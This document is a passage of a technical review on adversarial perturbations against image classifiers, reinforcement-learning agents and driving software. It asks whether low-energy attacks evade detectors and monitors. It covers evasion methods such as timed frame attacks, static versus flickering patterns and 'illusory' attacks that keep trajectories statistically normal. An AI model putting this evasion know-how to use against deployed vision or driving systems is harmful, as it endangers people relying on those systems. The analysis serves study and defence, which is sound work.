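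Some detectors score so well that any effect of energy is hard to see. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports detection accuracy above 98% for the one-step attack at every perturbation size it tested, with false alarms on 1% of clean images. The main sizes it tested were 8/255 and 16/255, which are not small.

### Why a minimal perturbation can be easier to catch

A minimum-norm attack leaves the image just past the decision boundary, which separates images with one label from images with another. A slight random change may push it back. Suppose the boundary is flat near the image, r is the distance to it, and the detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The noise therefore restores the old label with probability

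Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. This is 50% for an image right at the boundary, 31% at r = 0.5σ, 16% at r = σ and only 2.3% at r = 2σ. Blur and compression are not random in this way, but they can also remove part of a small perturbation. A clean image usually keeps its label under such changes, so a detector can flag images whose output shifts a lot. An attacker who spends more energy can move further past the boundary, where the wrong label is stable. On this argument, the higher-energy image should be harder to detect.

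Results for feature squeezing fit the argument, since lower energy can be a disadvantage to an attacker facing this detector. According to Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, the developers of feature squeezing reported that it detected all of Carlini and Wagner's examples on CIFAR-10 but only 55% of PGD examples, with false positives below 5% in both cases. The developers suspected that squeezing copes better with smaller perturbations. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gave a detection accuracy of 87.5% for these examples on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on handwritten digits. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger examples could get past the detector with little visible distortion.

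Roth and colleagues' own noise test gave the opposite result. They add noise to an image many times and track the classifier's raw scores. If the classifier currently predicts class y, the test measures, for every other class z, how much the noise shifts the score of z relative to that of y:

[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)],

where f is a class's score and η is the noise. It averages this shift over many noise samples and compares it with the usual shift for clean images. In a perturbed image, the noise tends to raise the score of the original class, even though that class rarely becomes the top prediction again.

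Roth and colleagues weakened PGD perturbations in two ways, by lowering ε and by setting a random share of the pixel changes to zero. In both cases, their test detected stronger perturbations more often. Weaker perturbations also fooled the classifier less often, and a perturbed image that is still classified correctly may not show the drift that the test looks for, so part of the trend may come from failed attacks. But the test also did worse on Carlini and Wagner's examples, detecting 91.6% of them with a 4.8% false positive rate, compared with 96.1% and 1.0% for PGD with an L2 limit. Roth and colleagues had calibrated the test on L∞ attacks and thought it would do better on L2 attacks if calibrated for them.

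They also measured the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Clean images were slightly closer to it, at 0.27 on average, than PGD examples, at 0.37. If these norms use the 0 to 1 scale, a flat boundary 0.27 away is more than eight standard deviations away for noise with σ = 8/255, so the noise would almost never push an image across it. The test works because noise shifts the scores in a consistent direction, even when the image isn't right at the boundary. On ImageNet, with ε at 2/255, the test caught 99.8% of PGD examples on one network, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, people saw a difference in 7% of pairs at that bound.

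*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector designed to catch both images just past the decision boundary and images pushed far beyond it. For the first kind, the detector adds noise and measures how much the output changes. For the second, it counts the steps a gradient attack would need to change the label again. Clean images need few steps, because a carefully chosen direction soon reaches another label even though random noise rarely does, while images far past the boundary need many more. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, attacks that ignored the detector failed the noise test, and attacks designed to pass that test became detectable by the step count.

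Later comparisons also don't show that this detector is consistently better against low-energy attacks. Yun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 its AUC was higher for Carlini and Wagner's attack (91.0%) than for PGD (58.6%), as the boundary argument predicts. On ImageNet, its AUC was lower for Carlini and Wagner's attack (80.8%) than for PGD (86.0%).

These results are easier to reconcile if the instability depends on how far the perturbation goes past the boundary, not on its total energy. Some images need a large perturbation before their label changes. A minimum-norm attack on such an image can use more energy than an attack that goes well past the boundary on an easier image, and still produce a less stable label. An energy penalty can bring a perturbation closer to the boundary by reducing how far it goes past it. But if the attacker saves energy by choosing a direction that reaches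 the boundary sooner, the wrong label may stay just as stable.

One version of the boundary argument does depend directly on the norm. If a perturbation of norm ε or less changes an image's label, the original image lies within ε of the perturbed one and has a different label. A detector that flags every image within ε of a differently labelled one will therefore catch every successful perturbation up to that size. It will also flag clean images within ε of a boundary, and there are more of these as ε grows.

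*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds detectors using limits on how fast a network's output can change. On ImageNet, they caught at least 98.8% of perturbed images at every L2 norm from 0.1 to 1.0. At a norm of 1.0, which is too faint for people to see in a brief view, the false-positive rate was as high as 55%, far too high for most uses. On handwritten digits, they caught every perturbed image, but the false-positive rate rose from under 3% at norms up to 0.2 to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. A large enough perturbation can escape detection, according to the paper. Lowering the energy does not help an attacker evade such detectors, and covering smaller perturbations produces fewer false alarms.

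### Attackers who know the detector

All the detection rates so far come from attacks that ignore the detector, except in the tests of stronger attacks on feature squeezing and of attacks designed to pass the noise test. Researchers have known for years that such results can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten published detectors and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial images. Many of the detectors missed adversarial images even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. According to Roth and colleagues, only one of the ten, which measured the network's uncertainty, was not completely broken, and it still missed 98% of the CIFAR-10 examples made to evade it.

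Roth and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it, and reported detection rates of 71% to 81% at false-positive rates below 5%. *Are Odds Really Odd? Bypassing Statistical Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) challenged the method within months. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes further work that exposed flaws in the test and traced them to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial images will work for all of them. Yu and colleagues reported a worst-case detection rate of 49% at 20% false positives for their two-part detector. That figure comes from the strongest attack they tried, so the true worst-case rate is at most 49%.

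Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explained why strong claims for detectors deserve suspicion. Suppose a system labels a clean image x correctly, and for every image within distance ε of x it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The system can then be turned into a classifier with no alarm that labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly:

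1. Run the system on the received image, which is at most ε/2 from x. If there is no alarm, keep the label, which must be right.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of the received one for an image that causes no alarm. The search must succeed, because x itself is one.
3. Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system's label for it is right.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites growing evidence that data limits robustness more than computing power does. A detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier without external data had about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later re-evaluations completely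 broke many of these detectors. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though it too would be impractical.

An attacker who knows the detector benefits from a higher energy limit. A higher limit allows every perturbation that a lower one does, so the best attack within it must do at least as well. The attacker can use the extra energy to fool the classifier and avoid the detector at the same time.

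Yun and colleagues tested detectors against such an attacker, counting an image as protected if the classifier labelled it correctly or the detector flagged it. They raised the perturbation bound ε from 0.01 to 8/255, which allows about ten times the energy. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of protected images fell from 75.4% to 33.7% for their own detector, and from 88.4% to 13.8% for BEYOND, a detector that uses a second, separately trained network. Part of the drop may come from the classifier, since smaller perturbations fool it less often, but either way the attacker succeeded less often at low energy.

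An attack aimed directly at the combined score left only 21% to 23% of images protected at 8/255, whereas ordinary PGD left 99.3% protected at the same bound and false-positive rate. For this detector, the attacker's knowledge therefore reduced protection by more than 75 percentage points, compared with about 42 points for the tenfold rise in energy.

The same detector did much better with a classifier trained to resist attacks, protecting more than 93% of the images the classifier had originally labelled correctly. That figure would need very strong evidence by Tramèr's argument, because it implies good classification at 4/255. Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks on their detector have yet to be tried.

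Testing images in batches may be harder to evade. Even when the attacker took it into account, Zhou and colleagues' combined test caught 82% of batches of 10 at ε = 4/255, and nearly all batches of 20. But many earlier detectors also looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

### The cost of false alarms

A detection rate also means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Yun and colleagues' detector gave these results for the one-step attack at ε = 8/255 as they relaxed its threshold.

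| False positives | Detected | Clean images labelled correctly and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.6% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 71.7% |

The same detector can thus be reported as having a detection rate of 58% or 99% against the same perturbations. If one image in a thousand is perturbed, then out of 100,000 images, the detector at the 5% setting catches 87 of the 100 perturbed ones and flags 4,995 clean ones. At the 1% setting, it catches 58 and flags 999 clean ones. Almost all of the alarms are false at either setting.

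Thresholds can also fail when conditions change. Yun and colleagues set theirs for 5% false positives and measured 5.6% on new clean images of the same kind. Their detector flagged too many clean images under severe but harmless changes, until they recalibrated it on clean examples from the new conditions. Zhou and colleagues note that their batch test may also respond to harmless changes. A defender who makes a detector less sensitive to avoid these false alarms will miss more weak perturbations, because their scores are often closest to those of clean images.

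Low energy is therefore most useful to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector and faces one that measures differences from clean pixels or clean features. It is less reliable against squeezing and noise tests, because the effect of a very small perturbation on the output may be easily undone. If the detector checks for other labels nearby, a small perturbation is the most likely to fall within the range it checks. An attacker who knows the detector usually gains more from designing the perturbation to evade it than from reducing the energy, and a strict energy limit makes such a perturbation harder to design.

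## How should energy be counted when a controller receives a stream of images?

A photograph classifier makes one decision about one image, but a controller may receive a thousand images in an episode, which is one complete run of a task such as a game or a drive. An attacker can perturb all of those frames or only a few, and can keep one pattern throughout or change it every time. Let δₜ be the perturbation added to frame t, with δₜ = 0 if the attacker leaves that frame alone. Three quantities describe the result:

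- energy per frame, ||δₜ||₂²
- energy per episode, Σ||δₜ||₂², added up over all T frames
- frame-to-frame change, ||δₜ − δₜ₋₁||₂²

Expanding the square in the last one gives

||δₜ − δₜ₋₁||₂² = ||δₜ||₂² + ||δₜ₋₁||₂² − 2δₜ·δₜ₋₁,

so it depends on how alike the two patterns are. A static pattern has no frame-to-frame change. If the attacker draws each pattern independently and the patterns average to zero, the last term also averages to zero, and two patterns of energy E differ by 2E on average. The table compares five ways of perturbing T frames, ignoring the moment when the attack starts.

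| Perturbation | Energy per attacked frame | Energy per episode | Average frame-to-frame change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static pattern | E | TE | 0 |
| Independent patterns | E | TE | 2E |
| One pattern, sign reversed every frame | E | TE | 4E |
| Every fourth frame only | E | TE/4 | E/2 |
| Static pattern at half strength | E/4 | TE/4 | 0 |

Energy per frame matters most when an observer checks frames one at a time, and energy per episode matters most when a detector combines evidence from all of them. A person watching the video may also react to changes from one frame to the next.

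Comparisons of episode energy can mislead. An attack that makes a car crash after 100 frames has a low episode energy partly because the drive was short. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames at once, so each frame appears in four successive inputs. If the attacker perturbs each input separately, summing energy over inputs counts four altered copies of each frame.

### Attacking only some of the frames

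Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed perturbing a game-playing agent only at moments that matter. Their measure of how much a moment matters is the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions,

c(sₜ) = max π(sₜ, a) − min π(sₜ, a),

where π(sₜ, a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state sₜ. If three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the gap is 0.86. If they are almost equally likely, it is close to zero. In Pong, the gap is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when it is far away. The attack perturbs a frame only if the gap passes a threshold.

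Lin and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on five Atari games, with an L∞ bound of 0.007, or just under two grey levels. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step. At the same strength per frame, attacking fewer steps cuts the episode energy by 75%, but each attacked frame is as visible as before. They argued that an adversary who perturbs every frame is more likely to get caught, but they didn't test this with a detector or a viewer.

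Later attacks used even fewer frames. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its two methods needed one to three attacked steps in Atari games, where the 2017 method needed five or six for a similar effect. In the driving game TORCS, one of the two needed a single step instead of about 80. But the most damaging moment may not be the best one for hiding. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that some attackers who want to stay hidden follow the opposite rule and choose moments when the agent values all its actions about equally. It adds that timed attacks lack a comprehensive measure of effectiveness and stealth.

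Halving the strength of every perturbation cuts episode energy by 75%, as does perturbing only a quarter of the frames, but halving the strength can hide the attack better from a monitor that checks each frame separately. Suppose the monitor is given the attacker's pattern and may raise a false alarm in only 1% of clean 1,000-frame episodes, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.001% per frame. If the attacker perturbs 250 frames, each with a d′ of 2, the monitor flags at least one of them in about 95% of episodes. If the attacker perturbs all 1,000 frames at half the strength, d′ is 1 and the monitor flags at least one in about 42% of episodes. However, a weaker perturbation may no longer change the agent's action.

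Timing works better against someone who looks at only a few frames. A technician who checks five random frames has a 76% chance of seeing at least one attacked frame if the attacker perturbs a quarter of all frames, but only a 1.5% chance if the attacker perturbs three in 1,000.

### How evidence builds up over an episode

A detector can also add up evidence that is too weak to trigger an alarm in any single frame. Placing T frames end to end turns them into one long image with nT pixel values, and the formula for a known perturbation in independent Gaussian noise still applies:

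d′ = √(||δ₁||₂² + … + ||δ_T||₂²)/σ.

For this detector, the square root of the episode energy determines detectability. If the pattern is static, d′ = √T·||δ||₂/σ, so it is about 32 times as large over 1,000 frames as in one frame. In the earlier example of a 64×64 colour image, 25 one-level changes kept d′ at 1 in a single frame. To keep d′ at 1 over all 1,000 frames, the attacker could still make only 25 such changes in total, among about 12 million values.

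Attacking only a quarter of the frames halves d′ if the detector is told which frames were attacked. If it isn't and it sums the matches from all the frames, the clean frames add noise but no signal, and d′ falls to a quarter of its original value.

When the detector doesn't have the pattern, it matters whether the pattern stays the same. A static pattern survives when the detector averages the frames, while the noise shrinks. An energy detector applied to that average has a separation of

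T·||δ||₂²/(σ²√(2n)).

If the pattern changes unpredictably from frame to frame, averaging the frames would cancel it along with the noise, so the detector has to sum the squared residuals of all nT values. The separation then grows only with √T. The table gives results for the 64×64 image with an RMS change of a quarter of a grey level, which the energy detector could hardly find in one frame.

| Frames | d′, known pattern | Separation, unknown static pattern | Separation, unknown changing pattern |
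|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 96 | 59 | 3.4 |

At 30 frames a second, a defender would find the static pattern within a second and the changing one only after several seconds. An attacker who keeps the pattern fixed to avoid flicker therefore makes it easier to find by averaging.

These figures assume that the errors in one frame are unrelated to those in the next, but real cameras and scene predictions often repeat their errors. If the errors in successive frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, 1,000 frames raise the d′ of a known static pattern about 7 times instead of 32. Errors that never change, such as those from dust on the lens, don't average out, and a static perturbation can resemble them. A changing perturbation is easier to separate from these fixed errors, because subtracting one frame's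 residuals from the next removes them and leaves the change. As with two neighbouring pixels, a perturbation is hardest to find when it varies in the way the noise does. Monitors that test an agent's whole trajectory also combine evidence over time, though some of them look at actions as well as images.

### When changing patterns flicker

Vision researchers measure sensitivity to flicker by varying a light's brightness and reducing the variation until the light looks steady. For large, bright areas, people are most sensitive at very roughly 10 cycles a second, and flicker faster than about 50 or 60 cycles a second usually looks steady. An attacker who reverses a pattern on every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video makes it flicker at 15 cycles a second, well within the visible range.

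People become less sensitive to fine patterns, by contrast, as the flicker gets faster, partly because the eye averages light over about a tenth of a second, or about three frames at 30 frames a second. If the speckle in each frame is independent, averaging three frames cuts its energy to about a third, so fast-changing speckle may look fainter than the same speckle held still. Frame-to-frame change is only a rough guide to visible flicker because it gives equal weight to fine speckle and to flicker in the whole picture's brightness.

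Movement in the scene also affects how noticeable a perturbation is. Flicker may stand out in a video of a parked car, where little else changes from frame to frame, but a busy street may hide it. A static pattern may be easier to notice when the camera moves, because it stays in one place while the objects behind it move, like dirt on a windscreen.

### Same bound, different attacks

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that chooses its actions from a running internal summary of what it has seen. All the attacks had an L∞ bound of 24/255 on 64×64 colour images. That allows an energy of up to 108.8 per frame, or about 87,000 over the 800 frames attacked in each 1,000-step episode.

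Their own attack, also called CIVA, aims to lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. It builds every perturbation from the same 32 patterns and smooths the mixture over time, whereas full-pixel PGD can change all 12,288 values independently in each frame. The table gives their results for a simulated walking task. The last column is the perturbation's average absolute change per pixel value from one frame to the next.

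| Attack | Reward lost | SSIM | Mean frame-to-frame change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVA | 26.07% | 0.710 | 0.646 |
| CIVA without smoothing | 26.84% | 0.675 | 1.750 |
| CIVA with 32 random patterns | 6.90% | 0.612 | 0.844 |
| Full-pixel PGD | 12.61% | 0.908 | 3.235 |
| One static pattern | 23.25% | 0.656 | 0 |
| MAD | 1.84% | 0.748 | 9.126 |

MAD, an older attack, pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from their normal values. The bound doesn't determine damage, similarity to the original or flicker between frames. CIVA did about twice as much damage as full-pixel PGD and changed less between frames, but each of its frames was less similar to the original by SSIM. The version with random patterns had the lowest SSIM in the table and did little damage. Smoothing reduced the frame-to-frame change by 63% and CIVA's damage by less than one percentage point.

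The ranking also depended on the task. In Pong, the static pattern reduced the agent's score by 14%, compared with 86% for CIVA. In Crafter, a survival game, both attacks reduced the agent's reward by 29.7%, but SSIM was 0.970 for CIVA and 0.527 for the static pattern. The averages come from five episodes per attack, and every Pong average is a whole number, which would be unusual if the five scores differed. Small differences between attacks may therefore not mean much.

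Wang and colleagues don't report the L2 norms of the perturbations, so we can't tell from their results whether the less visible attacks used less energy. Their measure of frame-to-frame change also doesn't determine the squared L2 change. A mean change of 0.646 grey levels could mean a squared L2 change anywhere from 0.08, if every value changes equally, to 5.9, if a few values jump from one end of the allowed range to the other. For full-pixel PGD, the range is 2.0 to 29. These ranges overlap, so the squared measure might rank the attacks differently.

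The flicker figures imply a minimum energy for some attacks. On the walking task, the perturbations from PA-AD, which trains a second agent to produce them, changed by an average of 20 grey levels from one frame to the next. They must therefore have averaged at least 10 grey levels per value, which requires at least 17% of the maximum energy. The same reasoning gives a minimum near zero for CIVA and zero for the static pattern, which could use the full energy without changing between frames.

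Wang and colleagues state that a smaller frame-to-frame change makes flicker harder to detect, and they call a bound of 24/255 a good compromise between strength and visual stealth. They don't test either claim, and their experiments included no people or detectors. The bound is three times the 8/255 at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected over 80% of perturbed photographs, though an attack may not use the full 24/255.

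CIVA's structure could also help a detector. If a defender works out the 32 patterns, the energy detector adds up only 32 noisy numbers per frame instead of 12,288. For the same perturbation and independent noise, this makes the separation about √(12,288/32), or 20, times as large. Recovering the patterns may be feasible because the defender has access to the agent they come from. Smoothing also makes successive perturbations more alike, which helps a detector that averages frames.

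### Attacks on driving software

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, AFM, that alters camera images with an image generator instead of adding a perturbation directly to the pixels. Its bound of 0.03 applies to the generator's internal values, so it doesn't limit how much any pixel can change. The paper compares AFM with other attacks on two driving systems, and the table shows the daytime results for one of them, SimLingo. An attack succeeded if it caused a collision, a departure from the road or a large enough deviation from the lane.

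| Attack | Success | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 79.5% | 0.407 | 0.745 |
| PGD | 95.5% | 0.346 | 0.795 |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 0.110 | 0.939 |
| PerC-AL | 71.4% | 0.089 | 0.973 |
| AFM | 87.1% | 0.074 | 0.961 |

PerC-AL, the colour-distance attack by Zhao, Liu and Larson, had a better SSIM than AFM but a worse LPIPS, so which attack counts as less visible depends on the score used. On the other driving system, TransFuser, PerC-AL succeeded in 97% of ordinary road scenes, but its SSIM fell to 0.196. AFM succeeded in 88% of the same scenes with an SSIM of 0.881. An attack designed to be hard to see can therefore produce obvious changes on one system and slight ones on another.

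When Zeng and colleagues raised AFM's bound, its success rate rose, SSIM fell and LPIPS rose. They describe this as a trade-off between strength and imperceptibility, and say that raising the bound beyond their chosen value brought little extra success and a larger loss of image quality. These changes are in the expected direction within one method, but the bound can't be converted into an L2 norm, which they don't report separately.

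They also had SimLingo drive ten simulated routes while they attacked one frame in ten. Under AFM, average route completion fell from 100% to 17%, and the off-road rate rose from 0% to 40%. If the nine frames in between were clean, the episode energy was a tenth of what it would have been with every frame attacked at the same strength, and the perturbation appeared as a brief flash every tenth frame. Average LPIPS was 0.075, almost the same as in the single-image tests, so it probably covers only the attacked frames. They didn't measure the flashing or test whether anyone noticed it.

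Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, used an ordinary pixel bound, so their results on damage are easier to relate to energy. They attacked the front camera of a route planner in recorded traffic scenes. The share of scenes with a collision rose from 30% to 51% as they raised ε from 2/255 to 8/255, and was 54% at both 16/255 and 32/255. Going from 8/255 to 32/255 allows 16 times as much energy but added fewer than four percentage points, so an attacker who wants collisions has little reason to use such a high bound. Extra computation had a larger effect, as raising the number of attack steps from 5 to 50 at a fixed bound of 8/255 increased the collision rate from 32% to 61%.

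Bouzidi and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible because the example images look nearly identical to the originals. They don't report a test with viewers, and still images can't show whether a perturbation flickers.

### What similarity scores miss in a video

These studies use SSIM and LPIPS to compare each frame with its clean original, ignoring the order of the frames. If an attacker adds a faint pattern to every frame and reverses its sign each time, both scores may be almost the same as for an unchanging pattern. But the energy of the change the pattern adds between consecutive frames rises from zero to four times the pattern's energy in one frame.

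Averaging over a whole episode can hide the frames that someone is most likely to notice. If 990 frames are untouched and ten have an SSIM of 0.3, the average is 0.993. The average over only the attacked frames is 0.3, but it leaves out how rare they are. Neither figure gives the chance that a viewer or detector would notice at least one of the ten frames.

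## Do automated monitors of control policies miss lower-energy perturbations?

A still-image detector examines each frame separately. A monitor attached to a controller also has the earlier frames, the commands the controller has sent and, on a robot, readings from other sensors. It may catch a perturbation too faint for a single-image test if the perturbation makes these sources inconsistent, and it may miss a large one that leaves them consistent.

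### What a monitor can compare

If a car turns left, the buildings in its camera image should slide to the right. A monitor can test this kind of expectation with a function f, usually a network trained on clean runs, that predicts each frame from the previous frame and the last action. It then computes the residual

eₜ = received frame − f(previous received frame, last action).

Suppose the attacker adds δₜ₋₁ to one frame and δₜ to the next. For small perturbations,

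eₜ ≈ wₜ + δₜ − Jδₜ₋₁,

where wₜ is the prediction error on clean frames and the matrix J describes how a small change in the previous frame alters the prediction. In a still scene J leaves the pattern as it was, so the attack contributes only the frame-to-frame change, δₜ − δₜ₋₁. Halving every perturbation halves that contribution, so lower energy does help the attacker. But a perturbation that changes exactly as the monitor expects the scene to change, with δₜ = Jδₜ₋₁, adds nothing to the residual at any energy. It shows up only in the first attacked frame, when δₜ₋₁ is still zero.

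Single residuals are noisy, so monitors often accumulate them. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k),

where sₜ is the anomaly score of the current frame and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 3, a steady score of 2 triggers the alarm on the seventh frame, while a steady score of 1.4 never does. A small cut in energy can therefore matter a lot if it brings the score below the allowance, and hardly at all otherwise.

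A robot arm also has sensors that measure its joint angles without using the camera. A monitor can use those angles to work out where the arm should appear in the camera image, then check whether it appears there.

Finally, a monitor can check an agent's actions. According to Franzmeyer and colleagues, Tekgul and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent's past actions formed a feasible sequence. Checks like this depend on what the perturbation makes the controller do, so its energy matters little once the action has changed.

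### Weakening the same attack

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing energy on its own with images, in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They ran two monitors on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a busy road. Both monitors measure how far brightness must move to turn one frame into the next. One raises an alarm when three frames in a row exceed a limit based on the median for clean play, and the other is a CUSUM test. Both gave the same result for every attack.

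| Attack | SSIM | Mean distance between frames (× 10⁻³) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 0.997 | 0.81 | Missed |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 0.746 | 1.63 | Detected |
| PA-AD, ε = 1/255 | 0.996 | 0.82 | Missed |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 0.589 | 1.34 | Detected |
| MinBest, ε = 1/255 | 0.997 | 0.88 | Detected |
| MinBest, ε = 15/255 | 0.656 | 1.75 | Detected |
| Rotation by one degree | 0.824 | 0.80 | Missed |
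| Slight shift of the image | 0.605 | 0.80 | Missed |

Going from 15/255 to 1/255 cuts the largest possible energy by a factor of 225. That reduction let PGD and PA-AD get past both monitors. MinBest, which lowers the agent's rating of its best action, was still caught at 1/255.

The last two rows show that the monitors don't respond to energy itself. Shifting the picture lowered SSIM more than PGD did at 15/255, yet both monitors missed the shift. Every frame shifts by the same amount, so the movement from one frame to the next stays nearly normal.

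This evidence is thin because it covers only one game, and Sun and colleagues give a verdict for each attack without a detection rate or false-positive rate. Their monitors also ignore the agent's actions, so they can't check whether a change in the picture is the one the last action should have caused.

Weakening PGD from 15/255 to 1/255 to hide it barely reduced the damage here, but only because PGD did little damage at either strength. The agent had a defence that cleans up its images, and it scored 29.0 at 15/255 and 30.0 at 1/255, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary agent under no attack. In Pong, by contrast, PGD at 1/255 took an undefended agent from a perfect 21 points to −21, while a similar image-cleaning defence kept the score at 20.8.

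He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, compared different attacks rather than different strengths. Their attack, AAT, takes earlier perturbations into account when producing each new one. It penalises each perturbation's L2 norm and caps it, at 1.5 for Atari games. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that cap allows an RMS change of up to about 2.3 grey levels over the agent's four stacked 84×84 frames. AAT reduced one Pong agent's average score from 19.8 to −21.0.

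He and colleagues measured the perturbations by mean squared error (MSE) and SSIM. They describe AAT's perturbations as minimal and say the other attacks produce frames that differ significantly from the originals. They also ran two detectors, EPS-AD and Layer Regression, on 1,000 perturbed states from each attack. EPS-AD measures how far the states are from natural ones, and Layer Regression checks for uneven effects across a network's layers. They conclude that AAT evades detection effectively.

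That fits the idea that low energy makes an attack harder to detect, but it can't establish it. AAT differs from the other attacks in how it chooses its pattern as well as in size, so even if the least-detected attack also had the lowest MSE, the pattern could be the reason. Only Pong appears in both the MSE examples (Pong and Chopper Command) and the detector tests (Pong, Seaquest and Qbert). He and colleagues also tried L1, L2 and L∞ penalties, but compared them by damage to the agent, not by detection.

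Their remarks on the other attacks suggest that larger perturbations are not always easier to notice. EDGE masked its perturbations effectively despite a significantly higher MSE, and AdvRL-GAN, which uses an image generator, produced natural-looking changes with higher SSIM despite a large gap in MSE. Within a single attack, the usual trade-off held, since weakening the one-step sign attack hid its noise better but did less damage.

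As He and colleagues describe them, neither detector uses the order of the frames. AAT's main feature is that it links successive perturbations, which might make them harder or easier than unrelated noise to detect with a monitor that tracks the sequence.

### Attacks that keep the history normal

A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Trajectory divergence is the KL divergence between the trajectories that an agent experiences without and with an attack:

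D = average over clean episodes of log [p(trajectory | clean) / p(trajectory | attacked)].

For fixed patterns added to independent Gaussian noise, D is the episode energy divided by 2σ², as it is for still frames. But if the attacker can replace one plausible history with another, D can be small however high the energy is.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task in which the agent observes the state and picks an action. The state is A a third of the time and B otherwise. An attacker who always swaps the two cuts the agent's average return from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes A two-thirds of the time, which a monitor can notice after enough episodes. A second attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent now observes A in ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ of episodes, the same as without an attack. Its average return is 1/6,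 so this attack does slightly less damage, but no test of the agent's observations can reveal it. Each swap is the same size in both attacks.

They then tested four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and making a one-legged figure (Hopper) and a two-legged one (HalfCheetah) move forward. The agents received at most 17 numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of images. The monitor, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns from clean runs how these numbers normally change. Franzmeyer and colleagues combined it with a CUSUM test and set it to flag 3% of clean episodes.

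The table compares SA-MDP, a conventional attack limited only by its L2 norm at each step, with an "illusory" attack that has the same limit but must also keep the trajectory statistically close to normal. Each figure is the share of episodes flagged, estimated from 200 episodes for each of five random seeds.

| Task | SA-MDP, norm 0.05 | SA-MDP, norm 0.2 | Illusory, norm 0.05 | Illusory, norm 0.2 | No attack |
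|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 76.3% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| CartPole | 80.5% | 100% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Hopper | 87.4% | 95.6% | 0% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

At a norm of 0.2, the monitor detected SA-MDP in nearly every episode but flagged the illusory attack about as often as it flagged clean runs, or less often. It detected MNP, a second conventional attack that works only on CartPole, in 100% of episodes at 0.2 and 86.9% at 0.05.

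Lower energy made the conventional attacks harder to detect on three of the four tasks, but only slightly, given that the allowed energy fell by a factor of 16. On Hopper, the detection rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.6 at the higher limit and 3.0 at the lower one. For a detector given a fixed pattern, d′ would have fallen to a quarter, about 0.9, and the detection rate to 16%. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that these simulated movements are highly predictable, so the normal prediction error is small and even a slight inconsistency is noticeable.

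Franzmeyer and colleagues also built a "perfect" version, listed with a budget of 1. It starts from a mirror image of the true starting position, which is as likely as the original, and each later observation follows from the one before. Reversing the noise in a single frame is similarly a large change that doesn't affect the statistics. The monitor flagged between 2.9% and 3.1% of these episodes, which is its false-positive rate.

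The illusory attack often did less damage because it had to stay consistent. On HalfCheetah, the agent's average reward was 2,595 without an attack, −1,644 under SA-MDP at 0.2 and −241 under the illusory attack. The difference was small on CartPole, where the average reward fell from 500 to 9 under SA-MDP and to 11 under the illusory attack.

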